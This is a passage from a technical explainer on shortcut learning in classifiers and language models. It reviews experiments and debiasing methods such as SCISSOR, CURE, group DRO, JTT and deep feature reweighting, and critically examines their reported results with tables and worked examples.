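Accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the template came from another area, and the largest model had the largest drop. Larger models did better on reworded versions of the usual templates. All three models still got at least 90% right when words in the usual template were replaced with their antonyms, but accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% when they were replaced with random words of the same parts of speech. So structure alone was usually not enough to produce the answer, although Shaib and colleagues open with an example in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

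The large drops are hard to interpret because the researchers made every template express a vague association, to avoid giving away the subject area. One template says that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. A composer could have a fundamental association with a country, a genre or a city. In training, the template often indicated which one was wanted, so using it was arguably part of the task.

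The experiment shows that a 13-billion-parameter model can learn such a link as readily as a smaller one when the training data contain no exceptions. The researchers didn't examine the embeddings, so the experiment can't show whether the link depends on clusters. Sentences that share a structure could well form a cluster, since the clusters that Aharoni and Goldberg found in BERT's embeddings partly followed style.

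### Examples in a prompt

The labelled examples in a prompt may also be skewed, for instance if all the reviews about food are positive. But a few reviews hardly form a cluster, and the developer can easily balance them. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, deliberately skewed prompts had only a small effect on GPT-3.5. The model may also have learned shortcuts in its earlier training, which the examples could strengthen or weaken.

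Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight language models, mostly from 2023, on HANS and altered versions of MNLI. They used prompts with no examples (zero-shot) and with three random MNLI examples (few-shot), and also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought). The table shows accuracy on the HANS pairs where the word-overlap rules give the wrong answer, averaged over the three rules.

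| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot with reasoning | Few-shot with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7B | 37.3% | 56.0% | 40.7% | 38.2% |
| LLaMA 2, 13B | 16.3% | 24.3% | 57.7% | 40.3% |
| LLaMA 2, 70B | 43.1% | 2.8% | 46.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4 | 84.5% | 87.5% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts with zero-shot and few-shot prompts. The few-shot results for LLaMA 2 fit this conclusion well. The 70B model labeled nearly every HANS pair an implication, whether or not it was one. The same model got 57.8% of ordinary MNLI pairs right, compared with the third it would get by always giving one answer, so it wasn't simply labeling every pair an implication.

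The other columns don't support a general rule. Without examples, the 13B model did worst and the 70B best. When the models had examples and reasoned before answering, accuracy rose with size. ChatGLM3, which has only 6 billion parameters, also called every HANS pair an implication in the few-shot test, so this failure isn't limited to large models. The prompt had only three examples, so the choice of examples may also have affected the results.

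GPT-4 did far better than any LLaMA 2 model, but OpenAI has not published its size. Reasoning barely changed GPT-4's average but helped the 13B model a great deal. This makes it plausible that newer models trained to reason at length would do better on HANS, but Yuan and colleagues' results can't confirm that.

### No examples at all

In zero-shot use, the developer supplies no labelled examples, so a skew would have to come from the model's earlier training. For example, most online writing about food might be favourable, or instructions used to train the model might pair one topic with one answer. Outsiders usually can't inspect these data, so a skew there is harder to find than one in a developer's own reviews.

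Yuan and colleagues found that irrelevant statements greatly reduced even GPT-4's accuracy when the prompt contained no examples. They added a true statement with a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each hypothesis in MNLI. This shouldn't change the label, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The model may link negation with contradiction, or the errors may come from the strangeness of the sentences. Accuracy still fell to 67.4% when the researchers instead added statements without a negation to the premise, so strangeness probably accounts for some of the drop.

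Shaib and colleagues looked for the link between structure and subject in models that other developers had already trained. They took tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions built from fixed templates, and changed the wording. On tweets from Sentiment140, replacing words with synonyms gave these results:

| Model | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 44% |
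| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% |

These gaps are weak evidence of a shortcut. Shaib and colleagues didn't know which tweets each model had seen with which template, so they called a combination in-domain if the model answered it correctly with the original wording, and cross-domain if it didn't. A model that got a combination wrong is likely to get it wrong again when a few words change, whether or not it uses a shortcut. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They didn't test reasoning models.

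### Polar bears on grass

The most common zero-shot image classifiers are CLIP models. Developers train them on pictures with captions from the internet, so that a picture and its caption have similar embeddings. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with captions such as "A photo of a flamingo" and picks the closest. The captions therefore serve as labels. If pictures of snowy landscapes lie close together and most of their captions mention polar bears, they form a label-skewed cluster in the pretraining data.

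Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested for such links with CounterAnimal, a set of about 13,000 wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Each kind appears against two backgrounds, one where CLIP does well and one where it does badly. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees.

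The next table lists CLIP models of increasing size, all pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images. The last column is the error rate on uncommon backgrounds divided by the error rate on common ones.

| Model | Common background | Uncommon background | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
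| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, and the drop in accuracy on uncommon backgrounds shrinks by almost half. But the larger models also made fewer errors on common backgrounds, and an uncommon background nearly doubled the error rate at every size. The larger models were better at recognising animals, but it's less clear that they relied less on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues say that their conclusion also holds on a measure that accounts for overall accuracy.

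More pretraining data alone made little difference. Going from 400 million to two billion LAION pictures reduced the drop for ViT-L/14 only from 17.6 to 16.0 points. With DataComp-1B, a more carefully filtered collection of about one billion pictures, the drop was 9.4 points. The reason may be that a larger sample of the internet contains the same skew and filtering removes some of it, but the researchers didn't count how often each animal occurred with each background.

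The drops are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds on which one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32, did best and worst. That model's own drop of 30.2 points is therefore partly a result of the selection, and they left it out when they compared model sizes. The selection also makes it unsurprising that many models trained on ImageNet had smaller drops than CLIP models. Second, a vulture may be harder to see in a tree than in the sky. Even the best ImageNet model lost 7.7 points, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with what CLIP learned.

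Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models on pictures in which 80% of each class had a particular background colour, then tested them with other colours. Training with captions gave no real advantage over ordinary training with labels. Because the researchers controlled the skew themselves, this is better evidence that skewed training data can mislead CLIP, although the colours were artificial.

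### Does a larger CLIP model have a better worst group?

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, offer a theory of how CLIP goes wrong. Let v be the embedding of a picture, u the embedding of a caption and s a spurious feature, such as a land background. They call the model biased if, among other things:

p(u | v) ≈ p(u | v, s)

They take this to mean that the model assigns s a probability close to one given the picture or the caption. Their theorem states that if "a photo of a landbird" has such a link with land backgrounds, the model will tend to call a waterbird on land a landbird. The proof assumes that the correct caption has a probability close to zero, but this does not follow from the definition, which covers only the wrong caption. The correct caption could match the picture even better. The theorem therefore describes how the error could happen but does not prove that it must.

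Their measurements are more informative. They tested zero-shot models on Waterbirds, CelebA and two mixed collections, PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and VLCS (photographs from four datasets). The table shows worst-group accuracy for a smaller and a larger CLIP model.

| Dataset | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.5% | 27.6% |
| CelebA | 68.9% | 74.0% |
| PACS | 82.1% | 79.8% |
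| VLCS | 20.5% | 4.1% |

The larger model was clearly better only on CelebA. On Waterbirds, its average accuracy was 8 points higher, but its worst-group accuracy was no higher.

Zero-shot use avoids the skew in a developer's own training set, which seems to help on CelebA. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA had 41.1% accuracy in its worst group, well below both CLIP models. On Waterbirds, though, their trained network reached 60.0% in its worst group, about twice CLIP's accuracy. The label may partly explain CLIP's low accuracy there, because a caption with the word "waterbird" could reasonably match a picture of water.

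Prompt wording can matter more than model size. When Ye and colleagues replaced the standard prompt with randomly chosen ones, the average worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds rose from 27.6% to 39.6%.

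## Can remapping the embeddings remove the effect?

If skewed clusters cause errors, breaking them up should prevent some of them. Yang and colleagues tried this with a method called SCISSOR, which puts a small network, the debiasing module, between a frozen pretrained model and the classification head. The module maps each embedding to a new one, and its training is meant to disperse the clusters while keeping embeddings with different labels apart.

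### One quadruplet

The procedure starts with Markov clustering, which finds the skewed clusters. Each training example from those clusters then serves as an anchor, and the program randomly picks three other examples to go with it. In the 200 reviews, a compliment about soup might get these companions:

| Role | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor (A) | Any example from a skewed cluster | "The soup was delicious" |
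| Positive (P) | Same label, different cluster | "The sofa is comfortable" |
| Intermediate (I) | Same label, same cluster | "The bread was lovely" |
| Negative (N) | Different label | "The desk fell apart" |

"Positive" and "negative" are only names for roles here, so a complaint can be the positive for another complaint.

Yang and colleagues split each quadruplet into four triplets and train the module with the triplet loss:

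L = Σ max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2)

Here, a is the reference example in a triplet, p is the example that should be close to it, and n is the example that should be far from it. The function d is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The loss for a triplet is zero once n is at least 0.2 farther from a than p is.

A simplified model shows what each triplet does. Every review has a position on a topic axis, at +3 or −3, and on an opinion axis, at +1 or −1. A and I are at the same point, so the cosine distance between them is 0. A is 1.8 from the sofa compliment and 2 from the desk complaint. A complaint about pizza would be only 0.2 from A.

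| Reference | Should be close | Should be far | Loss if N is the desk complaint | Loss if N is the pizza complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | N | 0 | 1.8 |
| A | I | N | 0 | 0 |
| I | P | N | 0 | 1.8 |
| A | P | I | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Nine in ten complaints in the example are about furniture, so N will usually resemble the desk complaint. Such an N differs from the anchor in both topic and opinion, so the three triplets that contain it have no loss. The loss from the fourth triplet, the one without N, pulls the soup compliment towards the sofa compliment and away from the bread compliment, which requires the module to reduce the influence of the topic.

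If the module removed the topic completely, this triplet would still have a loss of 0.2, because P and I would be equally close to A. So the loss keeps pushing compliments about food apart even after the topic is removed.

SCISSOR also depends on exceptions to the link between topic and label. It needs a P for every anchor, and the 90 food compliments have to share ten furniture compliments, so each of those serves about nine anchors. If every food review were positive and every furniture review negative, there would be no P and the program couldn't form any quadruplets. With more clusters, it could take P from another mostly positive topic, but the module would still have no complaints about food to train on.

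As the module moves the embeddings, new skewed clusters may form. Yang and colleagues therefore alternate between clustering and training until the Hopkins statistic settles near 0.5, the value for random scatter. They then freeze the module and train a linear classification head with cross-entropy. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the clustering as a one-time step, so it isn't clear how often they repeated it.

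The stopping rule is puzzling because a module that separates compliments from complaints should produce two groups of embeddings, which would keep the statistic low. A value of 0.5 would suggest that the reviews no longer group by opinion either. Yang and colleagues don't report the final values for each dataset.

### The gains

Yang and colleagues trained on the skewed clusters and tested on the balanced ones. They summarised the results with the F1 score:

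F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the examples a classifier labels positive that are positive, and recall is the share of the positive examples that it finds. The gains in the abstract are averages over three models, which differ considerably. The table gives the gains in points.

| Dataset | Gain in F1 for each model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GYAFC | BERT 8, RoBERTa 8, LLaMA 0 | 5.3 |
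| Yelp | BERT 10, RoBERTa 12, LLaMA 0 | 7.3 |
| Chest-XRay | ViT 12, Swin 5, DINOv2 6 | 7.7 |
| Not-MNIST | ViT 2, Swin 0, DINOv2 1 | 1.0 |

LLaMA gained nothing in F1 and at most 0.2 points in accuracy. It had almost no gap between skewed and balanced clusters to begin with, so the method had little to correct.

The gains for the smaller models are large, but they don't show that SCISSOR removed a shortcut. Yang and colleagues report accuracy with SCISSOR only on the balanced clusters. If accuracy on the skewed clusters rose just as much, the module made the classifiers better overall. That could easily happen, because the module is a Transformer layer that the ordinary classifier doesn't have. A useful control would be to train the same extra layer on the labels alone, without triplets.

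The measurements in the paper's appendix are compatible with a general improvement. On GYAFC, the score for how far the module moved differently labeled examples apart was 0.40 for both BERT and RoBERTa and 0.02 for LLaMA. Embeddings that separate the labels better should help on any test data, whether or not the original problem came from a cluster.

### How much do the clusters contribute?

Yang and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method. In the first, they trained with an ordinary triplet loss, which uses the labels but not the clusters. In the second, they kept SCISSOR but replaced Markov clustering with k-means. The table shows the average gain in accuracy over the ordinary classifier, calculated from the paper's results for all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

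| Method | Text | Images | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary triplet loss | 5.6 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| SCISSOR with k-means | 5.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| SCISSOR with Markov clustering | 6.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

Nearly four-fifths of SCISSOR's gain doesn't require clusters. SCISSOR beats the ordinary triplet loss by an average of 1.1 points. Yang and colleagues put the advantage at about 2 points, but only the larger differences are that big.

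SCISSOR beat the ordinary triplet loss in all 12 cases, which would be surprising if the clusters made no difference. But the margin was below 0.1 points in three of them, including 0.02 points, or one example in 5,000, for RoBERTa on GYAFC. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs. SCISSOR also draws four triplets from each quadruplet, so some of its advantage might come from training on more comparisons.

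The clearest benefit was on Not-MNIST, where the ordinary triplet loss lowered Swin's accuracy by 1.7 points and DINOv2's by 0.8, while SCISSOR raised both slightly.

Yang and colleagues conclude from the second ablation that the choice of clustering algorithm hardly matters. The two versions were within 0.3 points of each other in six of the 12 cases. But k-means lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points on GYAFC and 2.2 on Yelp, and lowered ViT's by similar amounts on the two image datasets. For text, SCISSOR with k-means was no better on average than the loss that ignores clusters.

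Markov clustering may have had an advantage in this comparison. The ordinary classifiers have the same scores in both sets of results, so the researchers apparently kept the training and test pools that Markov clustering had produced and changed only how they formed quadruplets. If so, the Markov version broke up the same clusters that defined the test.

The simplified model predicts a much larger role for the clusters. If triplets were chosen at random using only the labels, about 91% would have no loss at the start, because most compliments are about food and most complaints are about furniture. Training with the ordinary triplet loss would have to rely on the remaining 9%. But the ordinary triplet loss did almost as well as SCISSOR, which suggests that the real clusters were less like the food and furniture example, although enough training might also make up for a slow start.

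The other remedies in the comparison did worse. Average accuracy rose by 0.2 points with *RAZOR*, which rewrites training texts, by 1.1 with a method that corrects the classifier's outputs for images, and by 2.0 with invariant risk minimisation. Yang and colleagues attribute some of these weak results to the methods' failure to deal with semantic bias, but the ordinary triplet loss doesn't deal with clusters either, and it beat all three on average.

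Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, had already tried to improve a classifier by breaking up clusters. They trained a network on CelebA to recognise hair colour and clustered its embeddings with k-means. The clusters largely followed attributes such as gender and beards, although the network had never received labels for these attributes. They then searched for a smaller network within the trained one, using a loss that pushes apart images with the same spurious attribute and pulls together images with the same label.

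Le and colleagues report that their method had better worst-group accuracy than the other methods they tested that don't need group labels. CelebA has known groups, so this is more direct evidence that the method helps the exceptions than an average over balanced clusters is. But their clusters came from a network that had already learned the task, so we can't tell from this result whether clusters from pretraining cause errors.

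### Removing a named concept

CURE, a method by Kocak and colleagues, works on named concepts instead of clusters. GPT-4o gave each review in IMDB and Yelp a one-word main concept, such as "plot", and then merged similar concepts. Kocak and colleagues call it unsupervised because people don't label the concepts, but it still needs GPT-4o's labels. People rated ten labels per dataset on a five-point scale, and 100% of the ratings for Yelp and 70% for IMDB were above the midpoint.

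To find the skewed concepts, they computed the mutual information between each concept c and the labels:

I(c; Y) = Σ P(c, y) log [ P(c, y) / (P(c) P(y)) ]

The sum runs over the labels y. With natural logarithms, the sum for food in the 200 reviews is 0.45 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.18. It would be 0 if food reviews were evenly split between the labels. The reviews with the highest-scoring concepts became the training set and the ID test, and those with the lowest-scoring concepts became the OOD test.

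This score also depends on how common a concept is. A concept that appears in 1% of reviews, all of them positive, scores 0.007, while one that appears in half of the reviews, 60% of them positive, scores 0.010. A rare but completely skewed concept could therefore end up in the supposedly balanced group. As in the *SCISSOR* comparison, the two tests may differ in difficulty.

CURE first trains a classifier to predict the concept from the frozen model's embedding. It then trains a second network, the content extractor, to change the embedding so that the classifier can no longer predict the concept. The loss measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from uniform. With two concepts and the standard settings, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a loss of 0.37, and equal probabilities give zero.

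The extractor could achieve this by giving every review the same embedding, which would be useless. Kocak and colleagues therefore add a reversal network, which tries to reconstruct the original embedding x from the extractor's output. The extractor's full loss is:

L = L_concept + λ ‖reconstruction − x‖²

The number λ sets how much the reconstruction counts.

A last network, ψ, maps the original embedding and the extracted one, x_cont, into a common space. To remove the concept, Kocak and colleagues minimise:

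max(0, 1 − cos(ψ(x), ψ(x_cont)) − M)

Here cos is the cosine similarity and M is a margin between 0 and 1. If M is 0.1, the two versions of a review must have a similarity of at least 0.9, so the concept can make little difference. To strengthen the concept, for example when the data won't change, they use:

max(0, cos(ψ(x), ψ(x_cont)) − M)

With the same margin, the similarity must now be at most 0.1. Finally, they train ψ and the classification head together on the ordinary classification loss, which does not prevent ψ from bringing the concept back.

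### Results on films and businesses

Kocak and colleagues tested three pretrained language models released around the same time, including MPNet (2020). The table shows accuracy without and with CURE.

| Dataset and model | ID, ordinary | ID, CURE | OOD, ordinary | OOD, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 84.00% | 85.50% | 81.67% | 84.00% |
| IMDB, MPNet | 87.33% | 88.83% | 79.33% | 81.50% |
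| IMDB, RoBERTa | 88.50% | 89.67% | 78.83% | 83.50% |
| Yelp, DistilBERT | 94.75% | 95.25% | 89.75% | 92.00% |
| Yelp, MPNet | 92.75% | 95.00% | 89.00% | 90.75% |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 93.75% | 94.75% | 89.25% | 91.50% |

OOD accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points and ID accuracy by 1.3. If the same trained classifier produced both results, the gap between the tests shrank only from 5.5 to 4.3 points, and about half of the OOD gain was a general improvement. Kocak and colleagues don't make clear whether they ran the ID test with the version that strengthens concepts.

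All these accuracies are consistent with test sets of 600 reviews for IMDB and 400 for Yelp. At these sizes, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 2 points. It is probably smaller here because both classifiers labelled the same reviews. Most of the individual gains are still uncertain, though OOD accuracy rose in all six comparisons.

The 10-point gain in F1 on IMDB reported in the abstract is for RoBERTa alone, whose score rose from 74.85 to 84.51. DistilBERT and MPNet gained 2.2 and 1.0 points. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by less than 5 points. If half the test reviews were positive, these F1 and accuracy scores imply that the ordinary RoBERTa labelled only about a third of the reviews positive and missed 37% of the positive ones, while RoBERTa with CURE labelled about 57% positive. Lowering RoBERTa's probability threshold for labelling a review positive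 might have produced some of the same improvement without removing any concept.

In an extra test, CURE raised the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 from 70.67% to 73.83% on IMDB and from 93.25% to 93.50% on Yelp. LLaMA without CURE did worse on IMDB than the three smaller models, which fits poorly with the idea that larger models resist these shortcuts.

Kocak and colleagues also looked at which words influenced the prediction for one Yelp review, "the service was great". The ordinary DistilBERT gave "service" and "great" nearly equal importance, while CURE gave "great" more. This is consistent with CURE having reduced the influence of the topic, but it is only one review.

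### When the opinion gives away the topic

Removing a concept can also remove the information the classifier needs. In the 200 reviews, someone who knows only the customer's opinion can guess the topic with 90% accuracy, by saying "food" for compliments and "furniture" for complaints. A classifier can do the same with any embedding that reveals the opinion, so making the topic completely unpredictable in these data also means removing some information about the opinion.

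*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves a related result for methods that rely on a concept classifier. When the concept is correlated with the main task, the classifier may also use features of the main task, even if the concept's own features are enough to predict it perfectly. Removing the features the classifier used then harms performance on the main task.

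A simple version of this uses the topic and opinion axes, which now both run from −1 to 1. Suppose a developer deletes the direction from the average furniture review to the average food review. Most food reviews are positive, so this direction also points partly towards positive opinions. Deleting it leaves one number for each review, its opinion minus 0.8 times its topic.

| Review | Count | Topic | Opinion | What remains |
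|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food compliment | 90 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Food complaint | 10 | 1 | −1 | −1.8 |
| Furniture compliment | 10 | −1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Furniture complaint | 90 | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |

The 90 food compliments and 90 furniture complaints are now so close together that a little random variation would be enough to mix them up. The topic also remains, since nine in ten comments with a number above zero are still about food. Deleting another direction would remove the topic along with all the remaining information.

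In experiments by Kumar, Tan and Sharma, repeated deletion removed more task information as the correlation between concept and label grew. Eventually the main classifier did no better than chance. They also studied adversarial removal, which trains the main classifier and a concept classifier against each other. On most datasets, it left about as much of the concept as ordinary training did.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) tries to keep more of the task information while still preventing any linear classifier from predicting the concept. Such a method can reduce unnecessary damage, but no method can keep the opinion perfectly readable in the 200 reviews while hiding the topic from every linear classifier. A developer could avoid this conflict by training the concept remover on a balanced sample, with equal numbers of compliments and complaints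 about each topic.

In CURE's ablation, removing the reversal network lowered RoBERTa's OOD accuracy on Yelp from 91.50% to 79.75%, almost 10 points below ordinary training. Kocak and colleagues suggest that the extractor had given all reviews similar embeddings. But four of the six classifiers still beat ordinary training without the reversal network.

The reversal network creates a different problem, because it has to reconstruct the whole original embedding, including the concept. If it succeeds, the concept must still be somewhere in the extractor's output. Kocak and colleagues observed that training converged and took this as evidence that the two aims don't conflict. But CURE doesn't update the concept classifier while it trains the extractor, so the extractor may have made the concept undetectable to that classifier without removing it. Training a new concept classifier on the extracted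 embeddings would test this, but they don't report doing so.

SCISSOR is less likely to erase the opinion because three of its four triplets keep different labels apart. But it cannot distinguish a cluster of food reviews from a cluster of enthusiastic ones. If a cluster formed around words such as "great" and "delicious", the triplet without a negative would push clear compliments away from each other and towards compliments that were clustered with complaints. That could make clear opinions harder to recognise.

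Repeated clustering makes this problem more likely. As the module gets better at separating opinions, compliments should form one cluster and complaints another. Both clusters would be extremely skewed, so SCISSOR would treat them as shortcuts, although a good sentiment classifier needs this separation. Yang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary triplet loss did worse because it can create new skewed clusters, but some of those clusters may have been correct.

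One possible safeguard is to test a group before trying to remove it. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) describes a method that splits each class into two subsets and shrinks the parts of the embedding in which the subsets differ. If the split reflects a shortcut, some examples that had drifted towards the wrong class should move back towards their own. In the shop example, complaints about soup would move away from the compliments. The method uses such examples to retrain the classifier and gives no weight to a split that produces none.

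## Which other remedies work when nobody has labelled the groups?

SCISSOR and CURE change the embeddings. Most other remedies change how much each training example counts, or retrain only the classification head. Their results also help show which part of a classifier is responsible for a shortcut.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Researchers usually compare these methods with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which needs a group label for every training example. Group DRO averages the loss within each group g and minimises the largest of these averages:

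min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, n_g is the size of group g, and the sum runs over the examples in that group.

In the 200 reviews, ERM selects the cluster rule over the sentiment cue, which is 85% accurate, although the rule misclassifies every negative food review. If the cue is equally reliable in all four groups, its worst-group error is only 15%, so group DRO selects the cue.

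This objective isn't enough by itself, because a large network can fit every training example. The loss then falls close to zero in every group, which leaves no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO worked much better when they stopped training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Dataset | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
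|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping did little or nothing for ERM on MNLI and made it much worse on the image datasets, so the gains came from combining early stopping with the new objective. The combination's average accuracy was at most 2.8 points lower than that of ERM with early stopping.

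### Clustering within each label

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni et al., 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that uses clusters in place of group labels. It trains an ordinary classifier, clusters the classifier's internal representations separately for each label, and then minimises the loss on the worst cluster.

The 200 reviews show why it helps to cluster each label separately. Suppose again that the topics are at +3 and −3 on one axis and the opinions at +1 and −1 on another. If k-means divides all 200 reviews into two clusters, it splits them by topic, because that gives a sum of squared distances of 72, compared with 648 for a split by opinion. This puts the ten negative food reviews in a cluster with 90 positive ones. But the 100 negative reviews all have the same position on the opinion axis and differ only in topic, so dividing them into two clusters separates the ten food reviews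 from the 90 furniture reviews without anyone having to know that the difference is about food.

A badly chosen cluster probably does less harm in GEORGE than in SCISSOR. If the complaints split into mild and furious ones, GEORGE would make the classifier concentrate on the mild ones, which are reasonable for a sentiment classifier to learn. A cluster of mislabelled reviews would do more harm, because the classifier would concentrate on fitting the wrong labels.

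Sohoni et al. report that GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst hidden group by up to 15 points over standard training. This shows that clusters can help find groups with poor accuracy. But as with the method of Le and colleagues, the clusters come from a network that has already learned the task, so the result isn't evidence about clusters from pretraining.

### Giving mistakes more weight

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, JTT, that finds the exceptions without clustering. JTT trains an ordinary classifier for a limited time and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second classifier on data that contain several copies of each of those examples.

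If the first classifier follows the cluster rule on the 200 reviews, it gets the 20 exceptions wrong. Including each exception nine times gives every group 90 reviews, so the topic no longer predicts the label. But if the first classifier trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and no longer gets them wrong, so this method can't find them.

Liu and colleagues tested JTT on the three datasets above and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. The task there is to recognise toxic comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

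| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

JTT recovered about three-quarters of group DRO's advantage on average. On CelebA, however, its average accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 95.6% for ERM.

On Waterbirds, the first classifier's mistakes were a rougher guide than in the example. They included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but those images made up only 19.1% of the mistakes. The published figures imply that about half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that the classifier misclassified them because waterbirds are rare in the training data. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the set of mistakes, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to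 80.7%. Some of JTT's benefit therefore comes from correcting the imbalance between labels, which is a different problem from a shortcut.

### Comparing several sources

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses differences between sources of data. It searches for embeddings for which the same head is optimal on every source.

Suppose that 90% of food reviews are positive on one website and 60% on another. A head that used only the topic should predict that a food review is positive with probability 0.9 on the first site and 0.6 on the second, so no single head of this kind is best for both. If the opinion determines the label on both sites, a head that used only the opinion could be best for both. Training therefore favours embeddings that leave out the topic.

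To use invariant risk minimisation, the developer needs at least two sources with different skews and has to know which source each review came from. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Creager and colleagues that avoids this requirement by inferring groups from a first classifier's errors. In the SCISSOR experiments, invariant risk minimisation helped less than SCISSOR did.

### Retraining only the head

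Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network by ERM and then replaces its head, leaving the embeddings unchanged. It trains the new linear head on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from every group. The researchers took these examples from validation data with group labels, so DFR needs some group labels, but far fewer than group DRO.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
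|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR's worst-group accuracy is close to group DRO's on three of the four datasets and 3 points lower on MNLI. Once the embeddings are computed, training DFR's new head takes minutes on one graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images.

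The simplified model shows why a new head can be enough. When all four groups are the same size, positive and negative reviews both average zero on the topic axis. A linear head whose weights start at zero therefore gives the topic no weight in its first training step, however far apart the topics are.

If a new head is enough, the embeddings must have contained the core feature, and the old head must have given it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but about 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds scored 95.5%. The first network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, although it often classified images by their background when the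 two conflicted.

Pretraining may explain this result, because the network had already seen many birds in ImageNet. The researchers therefore trained a smaller network from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues. The shortcut was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of each image. The core feature, in the bottom half, was another handwritten digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle.

When the shortcut was always right in training, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new head trained on balanced examples could still identify the digit or the clothing quite accurately, but was much less accurate on the vehicles. When the shortcut was right 99% of the time, a new head did well on all three. So a network may represent the harder feature even when its predictions don't use it.

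DFR's success supports the earlier objection to the lemmas in SCISSOR, that a head can separate complaints about food from compliments if the embedding represents the opinion clearly. It doesn't show that the clusters are harmless, because the distance between topics may still explain why the first head relied so heavily on the topic.

The head isn't always the main problem. Networks trained on ImageNet often classify objects by texture when shape and texture conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new head on images with altered textures, which raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%, so the embeddings probably contribute to the bias in this case.

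Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results when they retrained the head on held-out data. A network may have memorised its training examples, including the exceptions, so the new head learns little from them. For this reason, Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, uses one part of the training data to train the network and another to retrain the head. He reports that this compares well with group DRO and JTT.

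### Looking for what different labels share

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) retrains the head without group labels. It starts with examples that have different labels but get the same prediction. For instance, a classifier might predict that a compliment and a complaint about soup are both positive, perhaps because of something the two reviews share.

The method freezes the network and learns a small set of directions, which form the columns of a matrix A. It then projects each embedding v onto those directions:

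s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

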